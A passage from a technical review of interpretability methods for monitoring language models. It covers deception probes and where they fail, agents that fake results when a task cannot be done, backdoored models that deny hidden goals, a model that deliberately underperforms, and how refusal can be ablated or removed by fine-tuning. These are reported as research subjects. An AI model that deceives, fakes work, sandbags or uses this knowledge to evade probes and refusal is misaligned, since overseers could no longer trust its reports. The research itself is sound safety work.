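Moustafa and colleagues directly tested whether deception probes work better at deeper layers. They trained probes on general examples of honesty and deception, reading Mistral Small 3.1 24B at 20% and 66% of its depth, and tested them on four other kinds of lie. The table gives the logistic probe's AUROC. The last two columns give an optimistic upper bound, from a probe that reads a follow-up question and was trained on the same kind of lie it was tested on.

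| Kind of lie | General probe, 20% depth | General probe, 66% depth | Same-lie probe, 20% depth | Same-lie probe, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself in a persuasion game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

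Reading from a deeper layer improved detection of the first two kinds of lie, although detection of the second stayed close to chance. It made detection of the third much worse and barely changed detection of the fourth. An AUROC of 0.13 means the probe usually ranks honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Reversing its scores would give 0.87, but a developer would have to know in advance to reverse them for this kind of lie.

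The same-lie probes did about as well at either depth, so the information was available at both. The general probes failed mainly because they had learned the wrong boundary, and more varied training data didn't fix this. Moustafa and colleagues trained separate probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. None was best everywhere, and a probe trained on a mixture of all three was never best. In a similar test on Gemma 2 27B, SAE features did no better than raw activations.

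A middle layer is a reasonable default for detecting deception, but the evidence doesn't support a single best depth. The researchers compared only two depths and didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant.

### When the model plays a character

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight published probes, one of them in two versions, on models playing characters who state falsehoods. The 15 characters included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer as an ordinary assistant.

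In the easier test, the ordinary assistant gave the true answers and the character gave the false ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting the character prompt. In the harder test, true and false answers both followed the same character prompt.

Another test compared true answers that broke a formatting instruction with false answers that followed it. The prompt asked for a sum such as 7 + 6 and told the model to put the answer in square brackets. The probe had to rank a correct answer in round brackets above a wrong answer in square brackets. The table gives AUROCs for ranking true answers as more honest than false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

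| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Apollo) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a motive to be honest or to deceive (Apollo) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
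| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" (Apollo) | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Yes or no to "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict facts in the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" (Anthropic) | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

With the same character prompt, Apollo's instruction-based probe, the "Did you lie?" probe and Anthropic's probe all did worse than chance. The last column suggests that they may fail to separate dishonesty from disobedience, an easy mistake because chat models learn to be honest and to follow instructions at the same time. The only older probe with a high score in that column is the one based on "Are you being deceptive?", but it isn't really an exception, because it tends to rank honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest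 ones.

Some probes also respond to how likely the text is rather than whether it is true. When the researchers filled the prompt with examples that made false answers more likely, the score of Apollo's instruction-based probe fell to 0.40, but the "Did you lie?" probe still scored 1.00.

The new probe was trained on simple true and false statements, plus cases in which the instructions required a false answer. Those cases broke the link between truth and obedience during training, so its perfect score on the obedience test is expected, and its result with the character prompts is more informative. Further confusions probably remain to be found, since on Gemma 4 31B the "Did you lie?" probe passed the obedience and likelihood tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 with the same character prompt.

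It is debatable whether a probe *should* flag these characters. A model that plays a flat-earther at the user's request isn't deceiving anyone. Von Klinski and colleagues reply that the user reads the same false content either way. The square-bracket test is harder to dismiss, because the probe gave a high deception score to a correct answer in the wrong format.

### Implanted and learned deception

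Anthropic's probe does poorly in that table, but Anthropic built it in 2024 for a different task, catching *sleeper agents*, which are models deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. The probe needs no examples of deception because its direction is just the difference between the activations for "yes" and "no" as answers to "Are you a helpful AI?". The work is now mostly of historical interest, but it showed that very simple probes could catch an implanted backdoor.

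An implanted disposition may be easier to detect with a probe than one a model picks up in ordinary training. Backdoor training teaches the model to switch sharply between two modes, in much the same way in every example, so the activations for the two modes may lie far apart. A sales model that gradually learns to mislead might do so only on some topics, and in ways that overlap with tact or enthusiasm.

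Cooney and colleagues give two related reasons for caution. They made 13 lying models by having a model act out a written description of a hidden behaviour, then fine-tuning it on the transcripts with the description removed. The lies probably still resemble prompted ones, whereas real deception could come from any stage of training. Researchers also have to show that a lying model believes the opposite of what it says, which favours models whose lies some method can already detect. Nobody has a well-verified example of a model that learned by itself to lie strategically about its goals, so researchers can't yet compare these 13 models directly with one.

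The simpler probes had trouble even with implanted lies. Some of Cooney and colleagues' models invented citations on AI safety, or silently assumed that the user was female, and denied it when asked. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5. Apollo's probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies but 0.52 on implanted ones. For the "Did you lie?" probe, the median fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes had an AUROC of 0.75 on the implanted lies, so they could still rank lies above honest answers somewhat, but a threshold set on harmless text no longer separated the two well.

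The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. Apollo's probe also performed at chance when the researchers prompted an ordinary model to hide what it knew about the user's gender, so it couldn't detect this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning made the lie harder for it to detect.

Larger probes have since done better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on up to 152,980 transcripts from 28 kinds of setting. The probes read six layers rather than one, spread between 30% and 90% of the network's depth. They tested one probe, a small transformer, on seven of Cooney and colleagues' models and one new model. They asked each model about hidden goals it had and goals it didn't have, and the probe had to tell false denials from true ones. Its AUROC was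 at least 0.90 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a secret about gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately did badly at mathematics.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a much simpler method. They asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe, so on these models the probe added little to the information available from the model's output probabilities.

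The probes also detected falsehoods that researchers hadn't implanted. Models developed in China sometimes repeat official positions on politically sensitive questions and sometimes answer truthfully. In every model but the smallest, all the probes separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of at least 0.98, so learned falsehoods aren't always hard to detect. But the test was fairly easy, because it included only answers that another model had rated clearly truthful or clearly deceptive.

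### Early in the response

Besides coming early in training or early in the forward pass, a warning can come early in the response, many tokens before the lie. The model runs all its layers for each new token, so a reading from the last layer at token 50 comes before a reading from the first layer at token 500.

The gap can be large for an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B tasks it couldn't properly complete, for example because a file was missing or a tool was broken. The agent could report the problem or fake a result. For each run, the researchers identified the decisive step, the first one that revealed which it would do, and used only activations from earlier steps.

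They averaged these activations over tokens and steps at every layer to get a summary $G$, then compared it with summaries of past runs:

$$s(G) = D^2(G, \text{honest runs}) - D^2(G, \text{deceptive runs}).$$

Here $D$ is a learned distance between a run and a set of runs. A high score means the new run looks more like the deceptive ones. Because the method combines all layers, it doesn't show which depth carries the signal.

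The AUROC was 0.894 using every step before the decisive one, and 0.904 when the researchers left out the last seven of those steps. The two figures may not cover the same mix of runs, since only longer runs have any steps left after seven are removed. A more serious problem for a live monitor is that nobody knows in advance when the decisive step will come. Counting from the start of the run is more realistic, and by that count the average AUROC was 0.512 after one step and 0.800 after ten. The signal therefore builds up as the agent works, and the task description alone gave these detectors almost no useful information.

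The labels record only what the agent did, so the result doesn't show that it had decided to deceive. The activations may instead reflect something like repeated failure, which makes faking more likely. The main experiments also include no monitor that reads the same steps as text, so some of this warning might have been visible without the activations.

Li and colleagues found that the signal has some connection to behaviour. They pushed the activations towards the honest average in runs the detector had flagged. Of the 216 runs that would have been deceptive, 121 became honest, but 13 of the 48 that would have been honest became deceptive.

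Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, looked for the moment of commitment within a model's written reasoning. They put four reasoning models in five situations where deception pays but nobody asks for it, including one where the model sells a used car and knows its defects. They then cut the reasoning off after a given sentence $k$, let the model continue 50 times from there, and counted how often it ended up deceiving:

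$$\hat p(k) = \frac{\text{deceptive continuations after sentence } k}{50}.$$

They call a sentence a *commitment juncture* if it raises this rate by more than 0.3. Suppose 12 of 50 continuations are deceptive before the car seller writes "I don't need to mention the gearbox", and 33 of 50 after it. The rate rises by 0.42, from 0.24 to 0.66, so the sentence counts. With 50 continuations at each point, a rise of 0.3 is about three standard errors.

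Depending on the model, between 16% and 58% of deceptive responses contained such a sentence. On average, it came 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning, which leaves time to intervene before the answer. Many responses had no clear turning point, perhaps because the model drifted gradually towards deception or was inclined to deceive from the start.

The researchers also trained classifiers to recognise these sentences in four of the situations and tested them on the fifth. Classifiers that used only the words reached an AUROC of at most 0.54. Last-layer activations gave 0.65 to 0.71, and combining activations with measurements of attention gave up to 0.76. The internal signals carried over to new situations better than the vocabulary did, but were too weak for a dependable alarm. The classifiers also saw the sentence they were judging, so they were not predicting deception in advance.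 The labels were imperfect too. In a maze game, for instance, any advice that wasn't on a shortest route counted as deceptive, even if the model had made a mistake.

### What a finished model's probe can warn about

These probes mainly detect deception that is under way or about to happen. A lasting disposition is harder to detect, as a model trained by Hollinsworth and colleagues shows. They trained it to steer customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and to deny doing so, but only if the system prompt said that the user was an enterprise customer. For users on the free tier, it behaved like the original model.

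At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials when an enterprise customer asked about the hidden goal, but only 2% when a free-tier user asked, which is no better than chance. The weights were the same in both cases, so the model was still disposed to promote Bird Labs to enterprise customers. But the probe reads activations, and with a free-tier user the model may not have represented the goal as its own, so its denial may not have been a lie in that sense.

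The result was similar for the model that did badly at mathematics. The probe's AUROC on the model's denials was 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the hidden behaviour. If a probe doesn't flag a finished model, that is therefore weak evidence about situations the test didn't cover.

A high score doesn't prove deception either, because it can come from a context that only resembles the lies in the training data, such as a prompt that mentions dishonesty or an answer that ignores an instruction. To argue that a model has a lasting disposition, a developer would need high scores across many different situations and low scores on honest answers in the same situations.

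The insurance company would therefore have to run its probe on conversations where an honest answer might lose a sale, much like those in its behavioural test. The probe would be most useful where a grader can't tell from the text whether an answer is a lie, for example when the model says it has no preference between two policies. The company would also have to probe earlier checkpoints to find out when in training the lying began, and the same probe may not work as well on them.

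## Tests that change the model: where refusal can be switched off or restored

A probe can detect a property that the model doesn't use, so researchers also change the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes. They have done this most thoroughly for refusal, which is easy to elicit and count.

In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) studied chat models modified to save compute by skipping some layers for some tokens. On harmful requests from one dataset, the original Llama model gave harmful answers 8% of the time, while two modified models did so 42% and 31% of the time. The middle layers already contained enough information to identify harmful requests, yet running or skipping a single later layer could change whether the answer was safe. Restoring one skipped layer reduced or increased harmful answers, depending on the layer.

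### Removing, adding and replacing activations

Most of these experiments use one of three interventions. *Ablation* removes the part of an activation $h$ that lies along a direction, and *steering* adds more of that direction. If $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length 1, then

$$h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r, \qquad h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha\,\hat r,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $h = (3, 4)$ and $\hat r = (1, 0)$, ablation gives (0, 4), and steering with $\alpha = 2$ gives (5, 4). *Patching* replaces the activation, or part of it, with the one from another prompt or another model.

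If ablating a direction stops a model from refusing, refusal may depend on that direction, or the ablation may have damaged the model more generally. Researchers therefore ablate random directions for comparison and check that the model still answers ordinary questions. If ablation has no effect, the model may still use what the direction represents, because later layers can sometimes recompute it from other information. Steering, which adds the direction to the model's activations, shows that the direction can cause refusals, but not that it normally causes them.

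### One direction or several

The idea that one direction controls refusal comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they chose the candidate direction that best prevented refusals when removed and best caused them when added, while otherwise changing the model little. Removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing 100 new harmful requests, nearly all of which they had refused before. Adding it made them refuse new harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

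They scored refusal by checking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and safety by having a second model judge whether the answer was harmful. An answer without a stock phrase can still be harmless, for instance if it is gibberish. They ablated the direction in every layer at once, so the result showed that the direction matters but not at which depth.

Models also refuse for reasons other than safety, such as missing information or a task they can't do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Most pairs had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were close to perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them made the model refuse more requests of all kinds. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. One made the model stress that it isn't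 human, another made it say that it was confused, and others made it warn about harm.

This similarity is partly due to strong steering. At the strengths reported for Gemma 2 9B, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful and 93% of harmless prompts, so the directions' effects could differ only slightly. Ablation showed clearer differences. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the time when a request was incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities. Using an SAE, Joad and colleagues found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to one or a few.

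*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals from ignorance with refusals for safety more closely. The researchers wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. A set might include a request for a fictional person's phone number, which the model can't know, and a request for a real private individual's number, which it shouldn't give out. The other two prompts were close variants that the model should answer. The researchers tested three chat models and a further-trained version of each, and kept only the sets on which all six models behaved as intended.

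The directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Probes trained on safety refusals classified 80% to 86% of the ignorance prompts correctly, but probes trained on ignorance refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The signal specific to ignorance became strong only in the last few layers. There, the logit lens linked the shared direction to words like "sorry", and the difference between the two directions to words like "presently" on one side and "illegal" and "privacy" on the other.

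Son and colleagues call this "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first settles on refusing and then on the reason. Steering offers some support. Adding the directions generally increased refusals, strongly in one model and only slightly in another, and in their example the direction specific to each kind of refusal changed the reason the model gave. The order of the two steps is less certain, because the imbalance between the probes was present from the early layers. The model must therefore distinguish the two situations in some way well before it states its reason.

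### From the content of a request to the wording of a refusal

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) looked at three of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. At layer 9, the SAE features most associated with harmful requests were about content, such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions. At layer 31, they were about the language of refusing, such as apologies and safety warnings.

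They then tested harmful requests and questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" For each kind of prompt, they switched off 250 features associated with it in one layer at a time, and had another model sort the answers into formal refusals, deflections (such as changing the subject) and neither.

| Layer and type of request | Refusal / deflection / neither, before | Refusal / deflection / neither, after |
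|---|---|---|
| 9, harmful | 100% / 0% / 0% | 95% / 5% / 0% |
| 20, harmful | 100% / 0% / 0% | 70% / 5% / 25% |
| 31, harmful | 100% / 0% / 0% | 75% / 15% / 10% |
| 9, about the model | 60% / 35% / 5% | 45% / 40% / 15% |
| 20, about the model | 65% / 35% / 0% | 40% / 50% / 10% |
| 31, about the model | 65% / 35% / 0% | 50% / 40% / 10% |

Switching off the features for harmful content at layer 9 changed almost nothing. The model may not have needed them, or it may have had the same information elsewhere. At layer 31, switching features off often replaced "I cannot" with a deflection such as "This is a dangerous request". At layer 20, when the model stopped refusing a harmful request, it usually did not deflect either. Each row covers only 20 prompts, so a single answer shifts a rate by five percentage points.

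An intervention can look more powerful than it is when the model deflects instead of refusing outright. On questions about the model itself, ablation at layer 20 cut the refusal rate, as measured by refusal phrases, from 100% to 35%, but the judge found no clear increase in how fully the model complied.

Khindkar and Povarova also added the direction for harmful requests while the model was answering questions about itself. The model still mostly refused, but its use of words about danger and harm rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the rate was 1.1 to 2.2. A direction can therefore change the wording of a model's refusals with little effect on whether it refuses.

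Depth also mattered when *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) removed a harm direction from one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Without intervention, the models refused 94.5% and 93% of requests, respectively. Removing the direction where the harm signal was rising most steeply reduced refusals substantially, but removing it at layer 4 or layer 30 reduced them by only 5 to 8 percentage points. Later layers may rebuild the signal after an early removal, and the model may already have turned it into the beginning of a refusal by layer 30 of 32.

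### Recognising harm and refusing

Because chat models usually refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, a refusal direction mixes how harmful the request is with whether the model is about to refuse. To separate the two, researchers need harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at two tokens. At the last token of the user's request, activations grouped by how harmful the request was. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model would refuse, so activations for a harmful request that the model was about to accept resembled those for a harmless request.

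Steering along either direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so refusals alone aren't enough to distinguish the two. The researchers therefore followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction tended to change the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

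The first result is stronger evidence than the second. "No" is the correct reply for a harmless request, but it is also a word that a refusal direction might promote. A commenter on the researchers' LessWrong post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, pointed out that a model that really refused would decline to reply. The researchers agreed that steering along the refusal direction may only draw out refusal words.

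Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the steering test with mixed results. Steering along the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen 2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B it seemed to reverse 23%, but it reversed none in a stricter test that matched the steering strength to that of a random direction.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) seems to contradict the separation between harmfulness and refusal. In five models, its directions for harmful requests and for the decision to refuse had cosine similarities of 0.69 to 0.86. But such figures depend heavily on the prompts and the positions in the text used to find the directions. In GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson found a similarity of 0.16 between a harmfulness direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from further along. When both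 directions came from the end of the request and from overlapping sets of prompts, the similarity was 0.98. High similarity may therefore arise because the prompts failed to separate the two properties, even if the model represents them separately.

Patching tests more directly what a refusal depends on. Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of similar requests, one morally acceptable and one not, and copied OLMo 3 7B's activations from one request in each pair to the other. Full patches copied the activations in full, while partial patches copied only the few directions that best captured moral content. The table shows how much of the full patch's effect each partial patch reproduced on the model's internal signal for moral judgement and on its signal for refusal.

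| Number of moral directions copied | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on moral judgement | 5% | 46% | 59% | 66% |
| Effect on refusal | 3% | 27% | 22% | 24% |

Copying more moral content kept changing the judgement signal but soon stopped changing the refusal signal. A single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, so refusal in this model seems to depend on a fairly narrow harm signal rather than on everything the model represents about right and wrong. But with 42 pairs, the confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal included zero. The experiment also measured internal signals rather than the model's responses, partly because the model refused only about 17% of even the most severe requests in one test.

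In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, partial patches at layer 12 reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, while the harm direction alone reproduced only 59% of the effect on refusal. Llama's decision to refuse also became fixed fairly early. Patching out harmful content lowered the refusal signal at shallower layers but not at layer 16. In GPT-OSS, changing the reasoning it writes before its answer could still reverse the decision in either direction, although the test covered only 17 requests. These models therefore don't share a depth at which the decision becomes final.

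*HARC* (2026) proposes fine-tuning that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions, so that a model that recognises harm is more likely to refuse.

### Bringing refusal back

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied six chat models that had almost completely stopped refusing after fine-tuning on harmful examples. They wanted to find out whether the models had lost the ability to recognise harmful requests or only the tendency to refuse them.

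The researchers trained probes on the original models to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned models. Across the six models, four depths and three repetitions of the fine-tuning, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995. In 67 of these 72 cases, the probe had a higher AUROC than a classifier that used only the words of the prompts. The fine-tuned models hardly ever refused, but they mostly still represented the difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

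The old alarm thresholds worked much less well, with an accuracy of 60% or less in 49 of the 72 cases. Suppose two harmful prompts score 3 and 2, two harmless ones score −1 and −2, and the threshold is 0. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 4, the harmful prompts score −1 and −2 and the harmless ones −5 and −6. The AUROC is still 1.0, but no prompt crosses the threshold, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. In the real models, the thresholds failed most where the scores had shifted furthest.

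A developer can reset the threshold using harmless prompts alone, for example by setting it so that only 5% of them exceed it. This helped in many cases but made some worse. On new prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, it raised average balanced accuracy from 0.60 to 0.71.

What the probes detected may have existed before safety training. Lee and colleagues also trained probes on the base models of three of the chat models, with AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the corresponding chat models. This agrees with evidence from released checkpoints that base models already represent harmfulness. Most of what the probes detect was present before the model learned to refuse, so it isn't surprising that it remained after the model stopped refusing.

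To find out where refusal could be restored, the researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same text. At one chosen layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original's, for the whole prompt and for each new token of the answer. The layers above kept their fine-tuned weights. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 92% to 96% of the harmful prompts before fine-tuning.

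| Layer restored (of 32) | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 0–1% | 0–5% | 77–91% | 90–93% | 92–94% |

Refusal came back abruptly between layers 12 and 15. The researchers defined the transition as the shallowest tested layer where restoration produced at least half as many refusals as restoring the last layer did. It lay between 47% and 81% of the way up the network, depending on the model. Patching in the original model's activations from a harmless prompt did not bring refusal back, so the effect depended on what the activations contained.

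The test shows that the layers above layer 15 could still turn a good activation into a refusal, even though fine-tuning had changed them too. It doesn't show that layer 15 itself contains refusal, because restoring its activations replaces the combined result of all the layers up to that point.

Restoring a single direction worked less reliably. In Llama, adding the original refusal direction back raised refusals to 37% at best, compared with 92% in the original model. In Qwen 2.5 14B, one attempt raised refusals of harmful prompts to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts, up from none. In OLMo 2 13B, by contrast, restoring only the main axis of the difference between the two models' activations recovered at least 89% of the effect of a full patch at the two layers tested. These results suggest that a single direction captures refusal better in some models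 than in others.

In all six models, the transition also lay deeper after fine-tuning on the largest set of harmful examples than after fine-tuning on the smallest set that removed refusal. Protecting the region below the transition did not reliably preserve refusal, because the change from fine-tuning moved to other layers.

### Choosing what to monitor

Suppose the insurance company's chat model originally refused to help customers invent claims, and the company wants to know whether sales training is eroding this refusal. A probe for harmful requests would probably still separate fraudulent requests from honest ones at every checkpoint, including those where the model had started helping with fraud. The probe could therefore show that the model detects fraud, but not whether it still refuses to help.

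Such a probe is better suited to filtering requests. According to *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a filter based on one Qwen 2 model's own harmfulness signal caught 75% of harmful requests disguised with persuasion techniques, while Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety model, caught 17.8%. The signal also survived fine-tuning that taught a model to accept harmful requests, so it is useful for filtering but a poor way to detect that a model has stopped refusing.

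A refusal signal from the end of the prompt is closer to what the company wants to measure, but it would be worth the trouble only if it weakened before the refusals did. If the company counts refusals instead, it should also check what the answers it doesn't count as refusals contain. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a count of stock refusal phrases and a safety classifier disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers. In 92% of these cases, the answer contained no stock refusal but the classifier rated it safe.

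The same distinction applies to deception. A sales model may represent that a policy excludes flood damage and still tell the customer that flood damage is covered. A probe for whether the model represents the truth would give much the same reading before and after the model became willing to mislead.

Interventions are too slow to use as the alarm, because each one requires the model to regenerate many answers. Patching also requires an earlier version of the model that the company trusts. Interventions are more useful for choosing which signal and layer to monitor. But a layer that passes the test at one checkpoint may fail it at a later one, so the company would have to repeat the test as training continues.

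## How a layer's readings change as training continues

Suppose the insurance company has found a layer and a direction that reveal misleading answers at step 100 of its sales training. By step 400 the weights have changed, and the same readings at that layer may no longer indicate misleading answers. Monitoring would be much simpler if depth and training time were closely linked, so that whatever a network learned early also appeared in its early layers.

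### Easy examples come early on both axes

Image classifiers do show a link of this sort. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) gave every image two scores. At each layer, they found the 30 training images whose activations were closest to the image's and took the most common class among them. The image's *prediction depth* is the earliest layer from which this class always matches the network's final answer. Its *iteration learned* is the earliest training step from which the network's answer stays the same as its final one.

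Suppose the votes at layers 0 to 5 are cat, dog, cat, dog, dog, dog, and the network answers "dog". The prediction depth is 3, not 1, because the vote changes back to cat at layer 2. If the network's answers at steps 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400 were frog, dog, cat, dog, dog, it learned the image at step 300.

On average, networks learned images with a small prediction depth earlier in training. This held for three kinds of network and four image collections. Baldock and colleagues also gave 40% of the training images in one collection random labels. Early in training, the network tended to put a mislabelled image in its original class, and it learned the false label only later. In the finished network, the votes shifted in the same order across the layers, from the original class to the false label.

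This correlation, like the similar one that Belrose and colleagues found in Pythia 12B, reflects how hard the examples are, not which layers learn first. It also doesn't show that a tendency readable at a shallow layer must have arisen early. A disposition to mislead customers affects both easy and hard conversations, so it isn't comparable to a single example with a single answer. The image classifiers also started from random weights, whereas the sales model starts fine-tuning with every layer already working. Prediction depth and iteration learned both depend on the final answer, so nobody can calculate them until training is over.

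Language models learn things in a fairly regular order. For *Language acquisition* (2023), researchers trained GPT-2 models from 48 random seeds and gave them 96 linguistic tests every 100 steps. The models learned the skills they eventually acquired in a similar order across seeds (a correlation of 0.743). This finding is useful for planning a large run from a small one, but it only covers when skills emerge in training.

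*LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) presents a browser tool that shows the logit lens's top word for every layer and token in a grid, with a slider to move through the model's training checkpoints. Its main example is the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of" in Pythia 70M, a six-layer model. "Tokyo" first became the top prediction at step 8,000, but only in the last layer. By the final checkpoint, it was also the top prediction one layer earlier, in layer 5.

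"Tokyo" was the top prediction at only 10 of the 38 checkpoints, and it was not the top prediction for most of the period between steps 12,000 and 56,000. The model learned the fact at step 8,000 if the first crossing counts, but at some point after about step 56,000 by Baldock and colleagues' rule. An alarm at step 5,000 would therefore have a lead time of 3,000 steps by the first rule and around 50,000 by the second. A disposition could come and go in the same way, so a developer should decide in advance whether it has to last for its onset to count.

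### Following a feature from one checkpoint to the next

A feature that responds to legal language might be number 812 in the sparse autoencoder for one checkpoint and number 3,040 in the sparse autoencoder for the next. Researchers have to match features between the two checkpoints before they can say that one emerged, persisted or vanished.

A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary for several checkpoints. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, ran the same text through two or three checkpoints of a model and trained a crosscoder to describe all the activations with one shared list of feature strengths, $f$:

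$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W_{\text{enc}}^{c}\,h_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat h_c = W_{\text{dec}}^{c}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}^{c}.$$

Here $h_c$ is the activation at checkpoint $c$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each checkpoint has its own decoder, $W_{\text{dec}}^{c}$. A feature's column in that decoder gives the feature's direction at that checkpoint. If the column has length 0.2 at an early checkpoint and 1.8 at a late one, the late checkpoint accounts for 90% of their combined length, so the feature mostly emerged between the two.

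They also measured how much each feature helped the model choose the right verb form, as in "the keys are". A feature can matter most in the middle of training. In Pythia 1B, for example, a feature that responds to plural nouns for people, such as "students", had 2% of its summed effect at the 1-billion-token checkpoint, 68% at 4 billion and 30% at 286 billion.

In OLMo 1B, accuracy on such sentences mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the middle layer's activations kept changing up to 3 trillion. Scores on a behavioural test could therefore stay flat while a probe on that layer became outdated.

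A crosscoder needs activations from all its checkpoints before it can be trained, so it suits a retrospective study better than a live monitor. Matching separate SAEs is easier to do as checkpoints arrive. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained SAEs on four layers of Pythia 160M and 410M at seven checkpoints. They ran each pair of neighbouring checkpoints on the same text and paired features whose activations across the tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5. In 2024, Yang Xu and colleagues instead started each checkpoint's SAE from the weights of the previous checkpoint's SAE.

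About 50 features in each model lasted through most of training. In the smaller model, 37 of 51 (73%) were already present at step 1,000 of 143,000, as were 29 of 49 (59%) in the larger one. At step 1,000, the smaller model still predicted text badly, with a loss above 5, compared with about 2.9 at the end of training.

Stecher and colleagues then tried to predict which features would last, using only how each one responded to text at step 1,000. The AUROC was 0.80 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger. As an early warning, the predictor would still raise mostly false alarms, because only 1.2% of the candidates lasted. Of its top 37 picks, 4 were among the 37 features that lasted, which is about nine times better than chance.

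By step 1,000, the lasting features already responded to largely the same things as they would at the end of training, but their directions were little closer to the final ones than random directions would be. Part of this contrast arises because the researchers selected features for stable responses, not stable directions. The later changes in direction still mattered, since putting the step-1,000 directions back into the finished smaller model raised its loss by 0.96, about as much as removing the features altogether (0.90).

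Many of these features responded to word endings or to connectives such as "however", and in the smaller model nearly all the damage from removing features came from those that responded to things like broken characters. None were safety features, so these results don't show that a feature for deception would form in the first 1% of training.

The smaller model's lasting features were also mostly in shallow layers, with 29 in layer 2, 16 in layer 5, 6 in layer 8 and none in layer 11. This somewhat supports the idea that shallow layers settle first, although the larger model had lasting features at all four depths. It would be risky to assume that later training won't affect a probe on a shallow layer.

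### When the output layer is still learning

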